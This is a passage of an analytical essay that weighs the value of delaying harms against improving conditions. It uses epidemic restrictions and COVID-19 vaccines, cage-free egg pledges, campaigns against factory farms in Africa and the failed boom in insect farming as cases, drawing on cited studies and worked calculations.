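An early restriction can still lower the final total if it is mild enough. Evain and Loeb ask what restriction would produce a final total of 73% for a disease with an R₀ of 3, a threshold of 67% and infections that last about three weeks. A government that starts while 90% of people are susceptible should lower the reproduction number only to 1.6 and keep it there for 31 weeks. If it waits until 34% are susceptible, it needs 11 weeks but must lower the number to 0.1, which would mean stopping nearly all contact. The mild restriction works because it lets the disease spread slowly, so fewer people are infectious when the population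 reaches the threshold.

*Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention* (2021) contains a similar result for an R₀ of 2. A restriction that lowered the reproduction number to 0.7 worked best if it started partway through the wave, while one that lowered it to 1.4 could lead to the fewest total infections if it started on the first day.

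Evain and Loeb prove that one unbroken period of restriction is always better than several short ones of the same strength and total length. The restriction should also be in force when the population crosses the threshold. If it ends before then, the disease rebounds, and if it starts afterwards, it is too late to prevent some of the overshoot.

### Whether a shift wastes resources

Evain and Loeb conclude that postponing the wave without making it smaller is worse than useless. If the public will tolerate three months of restrictions and the government uses one of them to postpone the wave, only two are left for making it smaller. This conclusion follows if infections do equal harm whenever they happen. They are open about this assumption, asking what restrictions can achieve "even in the absence of medicine to wait for".

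Infections may not all do equal harm, because hospitals can fill up. A patient who would have survived with a bed may die without one, so a lower peak can save lives even if the number of infections stays the same. Evain and Loeb treat hospital capacity as a limit that the epidemic must not exceed. In their example, hospitals can cope with 15% of the population being infected at once. The government holds infections at some lower level and lifts the restriction as soon as the rebound will stay under the limit. The total number of infections is the same whichever level it chooses, but the restriction is shortest, at 7.6 weeks, if it begins when 13.6% are infected. They infer that governments should not act long before hospitals are nearly full.

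In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020), a well-timed 28-day restriction reduces the peak from about 30% of the population infected to under 15%, but starting it a week late hardly reduces the peak at all. A government that is unsure how far the epidemic has progressed therefore has good reason to start early. If its only aim is a lower peak, however, it shouldn't start at the very first cases, because merely delaying the epidemic leaves the peak as high as before. Such a delay helps hospitals only if they use the extra weeks to add beds and staff.

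The larger reason to doubt the assumption is that a remedy may arrive during the wait. The advice from Di Lauro and colleagues, first released in February 2020, depends on how likely that is. If new treatments or vaccines are likely, a government that can impose only one short restriction should probably use it early. If not, it should save the restriction for when it will most limit the peak or the overshoot.

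The model gives rough numbers for the difference. Take a country of five million people, an R₀ of 2.4 and a disease that kills 0.5% of those infected. An uncontrolled wave would kill about 22,000 people, and a perfectly timed temporary restriction could save at most 7,400 of them. Suppose that a year from now everyone has had a vaccine that cuts an infected person's risk of death by 80%. Postponing the wave until then would save about 17,600 people, even if the vaccine prevented no infections. A delay of 5.7 weeks would save nobody, because the wave would still come before the vaccine.

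The value of the delay stays near zero until the delay is long enough to reach the remedy, and then it jumps, whereas for the chicken farms it grew steadily with the delay's length. In this example, waiting for the vaccine is better than the best possible temporary restriction if the vaccine cuts the risk of death by more than about a third. The expected saving is proportional to the chance that the vaccine arrives in time, so for waiting to be better, a vaccine that cuts the risk by 80% would need at least a 42% chance of arriving in time.

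Evain and Loeb are right to count the burden of waiting that long. If four weeks of restriction delay the wave by 5.7 weeks, as above, a year's delay would take about 36 weeks of restriction. Some places managed with less, because their lockdowns ended local transmission and quarantine at the border kept the virus from returning, so people could live fairly normally between lockdowns. The SIR model cannot represent this, because its infected share shrinks but never reaches zero.

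### What happened in places that waited for the COVID-19 vaccines

Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared 193 jurisdictions by excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends would predict. They identified five that had explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Over 2020 and 2021, these five averaged 2.1 fewer age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the other 188 averaged 166.5 more than expected.

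If the strategy explained the whole gap, it would have averted about 8,400 deaths in a country of five million. It probably explains only part of it, because four of the five are islands, and islands in general had an average excess of only 64.8 per 100,000. Compared with that average, the gap is about 3,300 deaths. Boyd and colleagues also found that government corruption accounted for part of the apparent benefit of closing borders. They found no consistent relationship between border restrictions and economic growth, which is evidence that the delay was not ruinously expensive.

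The count stops at the end of 2021, before much of Australia's wave, which is the same mistake as stopping at week 26 with the wave still to come. According to *The shift of percent excess mortality from zero-COVID policy to living-with-COVID policy*, Australian deaths stayed close to the expected number until October 2021, when the country began to live with the virus, and then averaged about 40% above it from January to March 2022. That figure is probably too high, because the expected number was the average for 2016 to 2019, with no allowance for a growing and aging population. Even so, some of the deaths that Australia had avoided by the end of 2021 were only postponed.

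By then, however, most Australians had been vaccinated. In *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns* (2024), Lin, Demirhan and colleagues studied death rates by vaccination status in New South Wales and judged that the early 2022 outbreak would have killed far more people without the rapid vaccination campaign. Because of the delay, Australia's largest wave came when each infection was less likely to kill.

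New Zealand is the clearest case of a successful delay. It confirmed its first infection in February 2020 and abandoned its elimination strategy only in December 2021, once vaccination rates were high. The Medical Research Institute of New Zealand reports in *Long-term mortality study highlights effectiveness of New Zealand COVID-19 public health measures* that many people died of COVID-19 after that, but deaths from other causes did not rebound substantially. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2024) note in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* that researchers frequently put the country's excess mortality among the lowest in the world. Boyd and colleagues cite a detailed study running to 2023 that supports this, so the advantage lasted beyond the reopening.

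Hong Kong also kept deaths low in 2020 and 2021, but *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a large epidemic there in 2022, more than a year after the first vaccines. A vaccine protects only the people who have received it when the wave comes, so the relevant date is when the vaccination campaign ends, not when a regulator approves the vaccine.

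A delay that lasts until that date becomes an improvement, with ε equal to the share of deaths that the vaccine prevents. (Whether waiting could similarly bring better values to the settlement of space is a separate question, because nobody can schedule a campaign to deliver them.) For New Zealand, the vaccine's date was effectively fixed, since companies abroad were developing it regardless. If every country had kept the virus out, the vaccine would have come later, because trials compare how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine, and they would have taken much longer with hardly anyone falling ill.

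## Cage-free reforms: an improvement measured in years brought forward

Like New Zealand's vaccine, better housing for laying hens may arrive even without a given campaign, through a later law or a change in what shoppers want. A campaign that gets hens out of cages may therefore only bring the improvement forward. Since at least 2016, evaluators of animal charities have been trying to estimate by how many years, and the estimate remains one of the least certain numbers in their calculations.

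### What a campaign asks for

Cage-free campaigners ask food companies to pledge that by a set date, often almost ten years away, they will buy eggs only from hens kept outside cages. Mendez and Peacock (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, describe how a coalition of animal groups pressured the retailer Costco in 2015, after talks had failed, with protests, newspaper advertisements and undercover footage from its supply chain. Costco made its pledge that December, and by September 2018 about 89% of the shell eggs it sold in the US were cage-free.

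A battery cage, the usual commercial housing, gives each hen less than half a square foot. In a cage-free barn she can walk, perch, scratch in litter and lay her eggs in a nest, although she may never go outdoors. The "enriched" cages common in the European Union are in between, with more room than a battery cage and some of the fittings of a cage-free barn.

Cage-free hens still suffer. Pelos (2022), in *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?*, a review for Animal Charity Evaluators, notes that farmers may still trim the hens' beaks and starve them to force a molt. Injuries to the breastbone, skin and feathers are more common than in battery cages. More hens may also die at first, but mortality falls to the level of caged flocks as farmers gain experience. In a more recent review, *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators nevertheless considers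 it highly likely that leaving the cage is a significant improvement.

Leaving the cage lowers a hen's harm rate by some fraction ε, which nobody has measured well. The standard estimate is the number of hen-years improved, meaning years that hens spend outside cages because of the campaign, and it does not include ε.

### The standard estimate

Most later work draws on Šimčikas (2019), in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*. Pelos gives the formula:

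hen-years per dollar = (hens affected × share of pledges kept × mean years of impact) / cost

The estimate covers pledges that charities won worldwide from 2005 to 2018. Each input is a range that Šimčikas considered 90% likely to contain the true value.

- **Hens affected: 240 to 390 million.** This excludes 79 to 180 million hens that would have been out of cages without any campaign, for example because California had banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.
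- **Share of pledges kept: 48% to 84%.** This assumes that campaigners spend little on holding companies to their word.
- **Mean years of impact: 4 to 36, with a mean of 15.**
- **Cost: $36 to $84 million.** This includes undercover investigations but leaves out campaigns for legislation.

Round numbers near the middle of these ranges are 300 million hens, two-thirds of pledges kept and a cost of $60 million. With these numbers, the pledges change the housing of 200 million hens, and the result depends on how many years of that change we count.

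| Mean years of impact | Hen-years improved | Hen-years per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 billion | 17 |
| 15 | 3 billion | 50 |
| 50 | 10 billion | 167 |

Years of impact matters more than any other input. The top of its range is nine times the bottom, compared with less than two and a half times for each of hens, pledges kept and cost.

How the reform compares with a delay also depends on how many years the reform was brought forward. If leaving the cage reduced a hen's suffering by a third (an invented figure), the harm rate was constant, and the farms still closed on their original date, then keeping the same farms from opening for three years would prevent more suffering than bringing the reform forward by five years, but less than bringing it forward by fifteen.

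### How evaluators choose the number of years

In 2016, Lewis Bollard of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy assumed that campaigns brought cage-free reforms forward by five years, and called this very conservative. Šimčikas reports that Bollard thought it equally likely that the companies would never have given up battery cages, or would have moved only to enriched ones. A coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills had largely endorsed enriched cages as recently as March 2015. Animal Charity Evaluators used a range of 1.6 to 14 years, with a mean of 5.6, based on how soon a law or a shift in demand would have produced a similar result.

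The mean of 15 years is higher partly because it is measured against a slightly different baseline. The costs include undercover investigations, so the baseline has to be a world without those investigations, where shoppers would probably have taken longer to object to cages.

Šimčikas lists several ways for a pledge to stop having an effect. A law may require what the company had promised, or shoppers may start to demand it. The hens then stay out of cages, but no longer because of the campaign. The improvement itself fades if the company goes bankrupt, its new managers forget the pledge, or it returns to cheaper eggs.

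"Mean years of impact" combines when a law would have arrived anyway with how quickly pledges lapse. If the law would have arrived in year 30, and 3% of the remaining pledges lapse each year before then, the mean impact is about 20 years. An evaluator who considered only the law would estimate 30 years.

### An improvement and a delay at the same charity

Anima International, an animal charity, commissioned an estimate of its programs in Poland in 2024 from two outside researchers, one of whom had made the 2019 estimate. For cage-free pledges, the researchers drew one curve for the share of the companies' hens out of cages with the pledges, and another for the share if nobody had ever campaigned professionally in Poland. The second curve rises mainly because the European Union might ban cages. They multiplied each year's gap between the curves by the chance that the pledges would still matter,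 since cultured meat or a catastrophe might make them irrelevant, and added up the results to get 26 years.

A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. The people the researchers asked expected a ban to take effect around 2055, about thirty years after a typical pledge falls due. The researchers put the chance of the pledges becoming irrelevant at 1.5% a year until 2049, and applying that rate reduces the expected benefit from thirty years to about 24. The possibility that the ban never comes raises the estimate back up.

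These estimates all rest on opinion, and a second version of the curves, based on the views of the charity's chief executive in Poland, nearly halved the result for past campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators had assumed that a Turkish charity brought its pledges forward by 20.5 years, or 14.3 after a yearly discount of 4%. The Polish estimate suggests about 40 years for the same campaign, because its researcher saw no way that Turkish companies would have given up cages on their own.

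Anima International also runs Stop the Farms, a program that helps residents oppose new chicken and pig farms near their homes. When it blocks a farm, other producers eventually supply the missing meat, so the benefit lasts only until then. The researchers guessed that this delay lasts a month with a probability of 45%, a year with 50% and ten years with 5%. The average is about one year, and half of it comes from the 5% chance of a ten-year delay. They thought the true figure could be anything from a week to 20 years.

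The table compares expected future results per dollar. Its last two columns weight suffering by intensity, and the first of these gives severe pain much more weight.

| Program | Animal-years affected | Days of disabling chicken pain | Suffering-adjusted days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free pledges | 62 | 50 | 540 |
| Stop the Farms | 55 | 1,732 | 1,222 |

The two programs affect about the same number of animal-years, but the delay averts far more suffering because blocking a farm prevents all the suffering of the birds that would have lived there, while a cage-free pledge removes only part of each hen's. That part is small in Poland because caged hens there already live in enriched cages. On the scale that emphasizes severe pain, a hen gains about fifteen times as much from leaving a battery cage as from leaving an enriched one.

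The delay's lead may not hold, however, because existing farms can raise more birds when a new one doesn't open. Supply and demand figures from the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk imply that only 24% of the blocked production would stay off the market. That would reduce the delay's score from 1,222 to about 293 suffering-adjusted days, which is less than the score for cage-free pledges. On the other scale, the delay would still be eight times as good as the pledges. The researcher who chose the catch-up times has since described them as somewhat random and asked readers not to take them seriously.

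A farm stopped in one country might also open in another. If a company builds in Romania instead of Poland, the chickens may live in worse conditions, and campaigners may later find it harder to improve those conditions. The researcher considered this a bigger doubt than the exact catch-up time, because it could mean that Stop the Farms does more harm than good.

The charity's campaign to ban fur farming raises the same problem. When a reader cited evidence on how long laws survive, the researcher replied that they had not considered repeal and were much more worried about production moving abroad. Investors would probably build in one of the many countries that allow fur farms rather than lobby Poland to repeal its ban. Some production had moved to Poland after other countries introduced bans. A law can therefore stay in force for decades while its effect on animals disappears within a few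 years. The researchers guessed that a fur ban would have an impact for six years. The researcher thought repeal was more plausible for a European cage ban, but doubted that this would change the estimate much.

### When the hens leave gradually

The formula assigns every hen the same number of years, usually the number by which the campaign brought forward the end of the transition. Grilo (2026) argues in *Estimation of the benefits of accelerating welfare reforms* that this is right only if the campaign brings every stage of the transition forward by the same amount.

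Suppose that 10 million hens live in cages and that, without a campaign, farmers would move them out at a steady pace between years 10 and 20. A campaign that shifts this whole schedule five years earlier spares the hens 50 million hen-years in cages. If farmers still start in year 10 but finish in year 15, the campaign also brings full implementation forward by five years, but it spares the hens only 25 million hen-years. An average of 5 million hens are caged during either transition, so shortening it from ten years to five cuts their time in cages from 50 million hen-years to 25 million. The benefit is smaller because only the last hens leave a full five years earlier, while the first leave at almost the same time as without the campaign.

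Grilo therefore averages the gain over all the hens. An evaluator who knows how many years the campaign brought forward the start, halfway point and end of the transition can average those three gains, counting the halfway gain twice because it affects both the hens that leave cages before that point and those that leave after it. Gains of one, four and five years give an average of (1 + 2 × 4 + 5)/4 = 3.5 years, although full implementation came five years early.

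The usual method can also undervalue a campaign. Suppose the transition starts six years early and reaches its halfway point five years early, but a few stubborn companies delay the end, so it comes only one year early. The average gain is then 4.25 years, but an evaluator who looked only at the end would record a gain of one year.

According to the charity Compassion in World Farming, quoted in Food Ingredients First's *Ten years on, UK retailers face scrutiny from animal welfare groups*, caged hens laid 66% of British eggs in 2006, half in 2016 and about 18% in 2025. Many retailers made their pledges in 2016. If the caged share had kept falling at the earlier pace of 1.6 percentage points a year, Britain would have reached 18% in 2036, eleven years later than it did. But this gap grew from zero in 2016, so egg production that went cage-free after 2016 did so about five and a half years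 early on average.

This calculation is crude. The earlier trend included the effects of older campaigns and of a European ban on battery cages that took effect in 2012, and nobody knows whether that trend would have continued. The pledges may also account for only part of the faster pace.

### Whether pledges change housing at all

A company might pledge to buy cage-free eggs only because its suppliers were already giving up cages. Mendez and Peacock, writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, tested whether pledges themselves made a difference. They collected yearly data for 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 on the share of hens in cage-free housing, the running total of pledges, whether a law banned cages, and how many birds avian flu had killed.

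Their statistical model separates changes within a country over time from lasting differences between countries, such as what shoppers prefer. They also used pressure campaigns to check for a feedback loop between pledges and housing. These campaigns target food companies and almost never egg producers, so they should affect hens only through the pledges. The check found no sign that such a loop biased the result.

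Each additional pledge raised a country's cage-free share by an average of 0.035 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). By this estimate, the 16 pledges that Canadian food businesses made in 2017 would move nearly 147,000 hens out of cages.

The result depends on the choice of model. Mendez and Peacock prefer one that keeps the predicted share between zero and 100%. They consider two simpler linear models unsuited to the data; those models put the effect at 0.014 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data also have weaknesses, since a supermarket chain's pledge gets the same weight as a small brand's and many countries don't explain how they count their hens. The main analysis leaves out Germany, which imports many of its eggs, although including it made little difference. Mendez and Peacock say they have moderate confidence in their findings.

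The average effect looks too large for the US. Companies there had made more than 413 pledges by the end of 2018. At 0.035 points each, those pledges would account for about 14 points, the entire rise from 5.7% at the start of 2016 to 19.8% in June 2019, but a Californian law and avian flu probably also contributed. An earlier model by Karolina Sarek credited pledges with between 2.1 and 10 points up to 2018. However, the 44-country data end before most of the deadlines, so they miss any later effect. The data are reasonable evidence that pledges move hens out of cages, but they cannot show how many years sooner.

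### Whether the reforms last

Open Philanthropy reported an early forecast by Sarek that just under half of companies making new animal welfare pledges would keep them. In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, announced that companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2024.

That is higher than the top of the 2019 range, but the coalition counts pledges, whereas Šimčikas tried to forecast the share of hens. The coalition's figure also leaves out 2025, when more than 1,000 pledges fell due, the most in any year. And campaigners have kept pressing companies to comply, which the forecast assumed would not cost much. If enforcement costs as much as winning the pledges did, the hen-years per dollar fall by half.

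Progress in the US has been slower. Nearly half of the country's laying hens are now cage-free, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). Fulfilling every pledge would have required 62% to 80% by 2026. Šimčikas estimated that 18% to 26% of American eggs would have been cage-free without corporate campaigns. On those figures, the country has made between a third and two-thirds of the change the pledges required, and some of that is due to state laws passed since the estimate.

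Several large companies have retreated:

- The grocer Kroger replaced its promise of 100% cage-free eggs by 2025 with a target of 70% by 2030, as The Humane League (2026) reported when it began a campaign against the company. Kroger's eggs come from about 15 million hens, so some 4.5 million could remain in cages even if it meets the new target.
- Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood removed their pledges, according to The Humane League.
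- The British supermarket Iceland dropped its pledge before the 2025 deadline.
- The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A calls its 2026 deadline uncertain and blames bird flu, as reported in Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*.

All of these companies backed away before they had gone fully cage-free. In the formula, their retreats reduce the share of pledges kept but do not change the years of impact for the other companies. Reversals after completion may stay rare for a while, because American producers spend $30 to $40 per bird on the transition and might have to spend a similar amount to go back. But the record is short. Danone has bought only cage-free eggs in the US since 2020, and Hershey since 2022. Even with a much longer record, we would not know when these companies would have changed without a campaign.

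Laws appear more durable than pledges. Switzerland banned cages for laying hens in 1992, and Mendez and Peacock found no country in their sample that introduced a ban and then overturned it. Arizona is a recent exception at the state level. After a similar bill failed in the legislature, the state's Department of Agriculture required cage-free eggs by administrative rule. In 2026 a judge ruled that the department had no authority to do this, according to KJZZ's *Arizona judge rules against cage-free requirements for egg producers* (2026). The rule was vulnerable because legislators had never specifically authorized it, and a statute would not have had that problem. At least nine other states still require cage-free eggs.

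The best evidence on how long laws last comes from outside animal welfare. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. This comparison accounts for repeal and for reforms that would have come anyway, since states that narrowly rejected a policy could still adopt it later. A 40-point gap that lasts a century amounts to an average of 40 extra years in force, well above the 5 or 15 years of impact that evaluators assumed for cage-free pledges. But the result may not apply to those pledges, because a company can drop one without a vote.

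## Farming that has not yet spread: industrial chicken farms in Africa and farmed insects

Cage-free campaigns in the US and Europe try to change existing barns, but much of Africa has not yet built industrial chicken barns, and in 2021 most of the world's large insect farms were planned but not built. Campaigners who reach an industry this early can try to keep it small for longer or get it to build better farms from the start. The value of a delay depends on how fast the industry would otherwise have grown, which nobody knows at the time. For insect farming, enough years have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

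### Africa's chickens

Africa has close to 5 billion farmed land animals alive at any time, according to Adhiambo and Stumpe, who work for The Humane League and the charity Animal Advocacy Africa. Chickens dominate in most countries. They cite projections that by 2050 Africa will have more farmed land animals than any region except Asia, and that the number will have grown by more than in Asia. Africa's human population may nearly triple by 2100, and people buy more meat and eggs as they get richer.

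*Preventive Animal Advocacy*, Che's 2023 report for the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, projects that Tanzania and Egypt will have more laying hens than the UK in about 15 years, that Kenya will in about 20, and that Ghana and Ethiopia will in about 30.

Adhiambo and Stumpe estimate that around 90% of hens in South Africa and 60% in Nigeria live in cages, and the share in Nigeria is rising. Nobody knows the share in Ethiopia, where most farmers keep a few birds in the backyard. Nigerian farmers buy cages almost as soon as they can afford them, so rising incomes will probably put more hens in cages unless something else changes. Many Nigerians also believe that hens are better off in cages.

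The best-known investment is also in Nigeria. In November 2024 JBS, the world's largest meat company, signed a memorandum with the government to build six factory farms for $2.5 billion over five years. An advocate in *Debate*, an online discussion among people who work on farmed animals, says the farms are expected to slaughter 150 to 200 million animals a year. A memorandum is a statement of intent, so JBS might build less than planned, or build later.

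### Starting early or working on existing farms

Che argues for starting early because early choices become hard to reverse, a tendency called path dependence. Once a country has intensive farms, people work on them, shoppers are used to the prices, and the industry can afford lobbyists. Matthew Hayek of New York University told Che that preventing industrialization is easier than undoing it. Adhiambo and Stumpe agree, and point out that South African campaigners are already trying to reverse an entrenched industry, while Ethiopian campaigners could still influence how theirs develops.

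Taiwan banned battery cages for laying ducks at the end of 2021, when only about 60 of its 400 duck farms used them, so most farmers had no cages to replace. Farmers also had a commercial reason to accept the ban, because more than half of Taiwan's exported duck eggs went to the US, mostly to California, which had its own cage law. Farmers in an African country where eggs are produced for domestic consumption would not have that reason.

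One opposing argument in *Debate* is that if growing cities and incomes will bring factory farms whatever campaigners do, money spent on slowing them achieves little and could instead help animals on existing farms. Established industries also tend to consist of a few large companies that care about their reputations, so campaigners can put pressure on them. One participant thinks that persuading poor countries to limit their own food supply is close to hopeless and could harm people's nutrition. Although Stumpe runs Animal Advocacy Africa, he suspects that work in Asia matters more overall because so many more animals live there. He adds that another $500,000 would increase spending on the African movement by 10% to 15%, compared with about 3% in Asia.

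Che estimated the cost-effectiveness of campaigning for a ban on battery cages in ten countries, five of them African. In the baseline, farmers put more hens in cages as incomes rise, following the usual pattern across countries. A successful campaign holds the caged share at the low end of the range for countries with similar incomes. Che gives the campaign an 8% chance of success if less than half of the country's chickens are on intensive farms, and 2% if more than half are. Che assumes that at most 51% of farms comply with the ban, and fewer where the rule of law is weak. The estimate counts only the benefit of moving a hen from a battery cage to a larger, enriched one.

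On these assumptions, the campaigns gain an average of 111.5 welfare points per dollar over 60 years, where a welfare point is a unit on a scale of animals' living conditions. The report's summary gives 242 without explaining the difference. The African countries average 37 points per dollar and the Asian ones 186. About 70% of the African benefit comes after year 30, so it depends on farmers still obeying the ban in the 2050s and beyond.

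Che's campaign might also only delay cages instead of achieving a lasting improvement. Suppose the ban only made farmers wait to buy cages until incomes were 10% higher than the level at which they would otherwise have bought them. Che's growth figures for poorer countries imply that income per head rises by about 2.6% a year, so the ban would delay the cages by less than four years.

A comparison of two hypothetical countries shows how much the difference between 8% and 2% matters. In the first, no hens are in cages now, but the number will rise by a million a year for forty years. In the second, 40 million hens are already in cages, and that number will not change. A campaign costs the same in either country, and if it succeeds, it leads to a law that keeps all hens out of cages for as long as the law lasts.

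| Years the law lasts | Expected hen-years out of cages, growing industry (8% chance) | Expected hen-years out of cages, existing industry (2% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 million | 8 million |
| 15 | 9 million | 12 million |
| 20 | 16 million | 16 million |
| 40 | 64 million | 32 million |

A campaign in the existing industry is therefore the better choice if reforms last 15 years, the average that evaluators assumed for cage-free pledges, and an early campaign is better if they last 40 years, as the study of American referendums suggests they might. But both of Che's percentages are guesses. If an early campaign had only a 4% chance of success, its law would have to last 40 years just to match the campaign in the existing industry.

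Charity Entrepreneurship decided not to recommend the idea to people starting charities. It found the problem serious but saw little evidence that advocates could win such laws in poorer countries and get them enforced. In 2012 most Indian states accepted that battery cages broke a 1960 cruelty law, but Animal Equality found the cages still in use in 2017. Tanzania passed an animal welfare act in 2008 and had not prosecuted anyone under it by 2014.

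### Measures that slow the farms and measures that improve them

One way to slow the spread of factory farms is to cut off their loans. Che describes a coalition, with the equivalent of about ten full-time staff, that lobbies development banks such as the World Bank. It has run 10 to 15 campaigns and had one big success, blocking a loan to the Brazilian meat company Marfrig. By Che's rough estimate, the World Bank provides just under 1% of the world's agricultural finance, so companies can borrow from many other lenders.

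Campaigners can also oppose subsidies. Slovakia abolished its meat subsidies in the early 1990s, and its people consumed fewer animal products for two decades despite a growing economy. New Zealand also ended farm subsidies, but meat consumption didn't fall. Higher prices seem to reduce demand for eggs much less than for meat. In the research Che cites, mostly from rich countries, a 10% price rise reduces purchases of meat by about 7% and of eggs by only 2.7%. If egg consumption were growing at 3% a year, a 10% price rise would set it back by less than a year. Families who kept buying eggs would bear most of the cost, which is left out if we count only harm to hens.

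Environmental permits are another option. Che cites a survey in which 30 of 34 countries had policies on manure, but enforcement was often weak. Advocates may find allies more easily on environmental issues than on animal welfare. A participant in *Debate* doubts that animal advocates could stop a project like JBS's alone and suggests working with people worried about pollution, lost jobs or foreign control of food.

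Measures to improve the farms include cage bans, such as the one Bhutan announced in 2013, and company pledges. Adhiambo and Stumpe report that a coalition of African groups had secured 64 regional cage-free commitments by 2025, up from about 12 a year earlier. Supply chains in much of Africa are informal, so it is hard to check whether companies keep their pledges. Some groups also help farmers directly. In Ghana, the Animal Welfare League and the national poultry association ran workshops in the main poultry-producing regions, and these led to directories of cage-free farms.

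*How Africa Can (and Must) Skip the 30-Year Animal Welfare Evolution*, a 2026 essay by advocates working on the continent, argues that African countries could achieve in 5 to 10 years the kind of reform that took Europe 20 to 30. Its proposals include linking animal welfare to food safety and persuading governments to adopt standards before the public demands them. A commenter replies that average income per head was about $15,500 in the European Union in 1990 and is about $2,300 in Ghana today, and that inspectors cannot enforce rules on farms that sell through informal markets. The essay acknowledges both problems, and its timetable looks optimistic, since Europe took 13 years just to phase out battery cages after agreeing to ban them.

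Early standards can also favor cages. The African Organisation for Standardisation, which has 44 member countries, claimed in a draft standard that the cage system "guarantees the welfare of birds while laying". Thirty-five organizations signed a letter against the draft, which had not been published when the essay appeared. If governments adopted such a standard and farmers built to it, reversing it would be as hard for campaigners as reversing a cage ban would be for the industry.

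A development bank could combine the two approaches by lending only to farms that meet welfare conditions. Kikiope Oluwarore, a veterinary public-health expert whom Che interviewed, thinks farmers would still take the loans. The farms might then open on schedule but with better barns, so campaigners could do some good without stopping the project.

### Where a blocked farm goes

Stopping a farm averts harm only if the same animals are not farmed elsewhere instead. Suppose that JBS's Nigerian farms would slaughter 175 million animals a year, the middle of the advocate's range, for 20 years, and that an outside event would close them at the end of that period even if they opened late. If campaigners block the finance and another lender replaces it a year later, the farms slaughter 175 million fewer animals. If the project is permanently cancelled and no other farms replace it, 3.5 billion fewer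 animals are slaughtered. If JBS immediately builds the same farms in another country, the reduction is zero.

A 5% chance of permanent cancellation is therefore worth as much as a guaranteed one-year delay. Like the Polish estimate for blocked farms, this estimate is very sensitive to a small probability that nobody has measured.

The available evidence suggests that replacement is common. One of Che's interviewees, who lobbies the World Bank, said that blocked loans are "almost certainly replaced". When China tightened its pollution rules, thousands of livestock farms near cities and sensitive land had to close or relocate, so some of the harm moved. In *Debate*, even a participant sympathetic to an early ban expects that JBS would try to expand elsewhere. But a farm that sells fresh eggs to Nigerian shoppers can't simply move to Brazil. If its owners gave up, smaller Nigerian farms might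 supply those shoppers instead, and whether this helped the hens would depend on whether those farms used cages.

Improvements can also move harm elsewhere. Ayubu Nnko, a Tanzanian advocate, told Che that when Western companies go cage-free, many of the old cages end up in Africa. Cheap second-hand cages could let African farmers adopt cages sooner. A full estimate of the benefit of a European cage-free campaign would subtract the harm to hens kept in these cages, although some farmers would have bought new cages anyway.

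### The insect boom that did not come

In *The Promise and Perils of Insect Farming*, Bollard (2021) put world output of farmed insects at 10,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year. The agricultural company ADM expected 1 million tonnes by 2027, and Rabobank, a Dutch bank, expected 500,000 by 2030. An industry survey predicted 3 million tonnes by 2030 in Europe alone. Bollard summarized these forecasts as 10- to 300-fold growth within a decade. The 300-fold figure comes from dividing the highest forecast by the lowest estimate of existing output, so the range is wide partly because the industry's size at the time was uncertain.

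Investors took the forecasts seriously. Within a year, the French companies Ÿnsect and Innovafeed raised $372 million and $165 million, more than the whole industry had raised before. Ÿnsect said it would soon produce 230,000 tonnes a year by itself.

Ÿnsect filed for insolvency in February 2025 after failing to raise money to expand production at its main plant, according to Sifted's *What does Ÿnsect's slow collapse mean for the insect protein industry?* (2025). A French court ordered its liquidation that December. AgTechNavigator's *Ÿnsect's collapse raises big questions* (2025) attributes the failure to a highly automated design that cost too much to scale up, even after the company had raised more than €600 million.

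Innovafeed survived, but it is now more cautious. FrenchWeb's *INNOVAFEED lève 51 millions d'euros tout en supprimant 60 postes* reports that in June 2026 the company raised €51 million from existing shareholders and planned to cut about 60 jobs. The money was for sales and improving its existing equipment, with no new factory planned. Innovafeed told AgFunderNews, in *Insect ag recalibrates after a brutal shakeout*, that its plans for a plant in Illinois were "very much alive". Meticulous Research, a market-research firm, reports that Innovafeed suspended its pilot there in autumn 2025.

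Aspire's Canadian cricket plant, which the Manitoba Co-operator says was supposed to produce 12,000 tonnes a year, went into receivership. The Danish firm ENORM collapsed too. The Dutch firm Protix shelved a plant in Poland and put another in Nebraska on hold.

Some companies are still building plants. Tech.eu's *Volare opens €15M 10,000 m² insect protein factory, secures €7.1M to scale* (2026) describes a new one in Finland, designed to be simpler and cheaper than the early companies' plants. Even so, in Food Ingredients First's *How insect protein scale-up is reducing costs and carbon*, an Innovafeed executive estimated the world's 2026 supply of insect meal at only a little over 15,000 tonnes. Petfood Industry's *Insect protein's reality check* notes that analysts disagree on the size of the market but that sales have fallen far short of projections.

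### What a year's delay was worth

If campaigners had won a one-year moratorium on growth in 2021, the harm averted by the end of 2026 would be the final year's output minus the first year's, as with the moratorium on chicken barns.

The table is based on an assumed output of 10,000 tonnes in 2021. In each forecast, output grows by a constant percentage each year to the target, while on the actual path it rises by 1,000 tonnes a year to 15,000. For comparison, the last column shows a welfare standard that reduces the harm per tonne by 10% from 2021.

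| Path | Output in 2026 | Averted by a one-year delay | Averted by a 10% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM's forecast | 464,000 tonnes | 454,000 tonnes | 86,000 tonnes |
| Rabobank's forecast | 88,000 tonnes | 78,000 tonnes | 23,000 tonnes |
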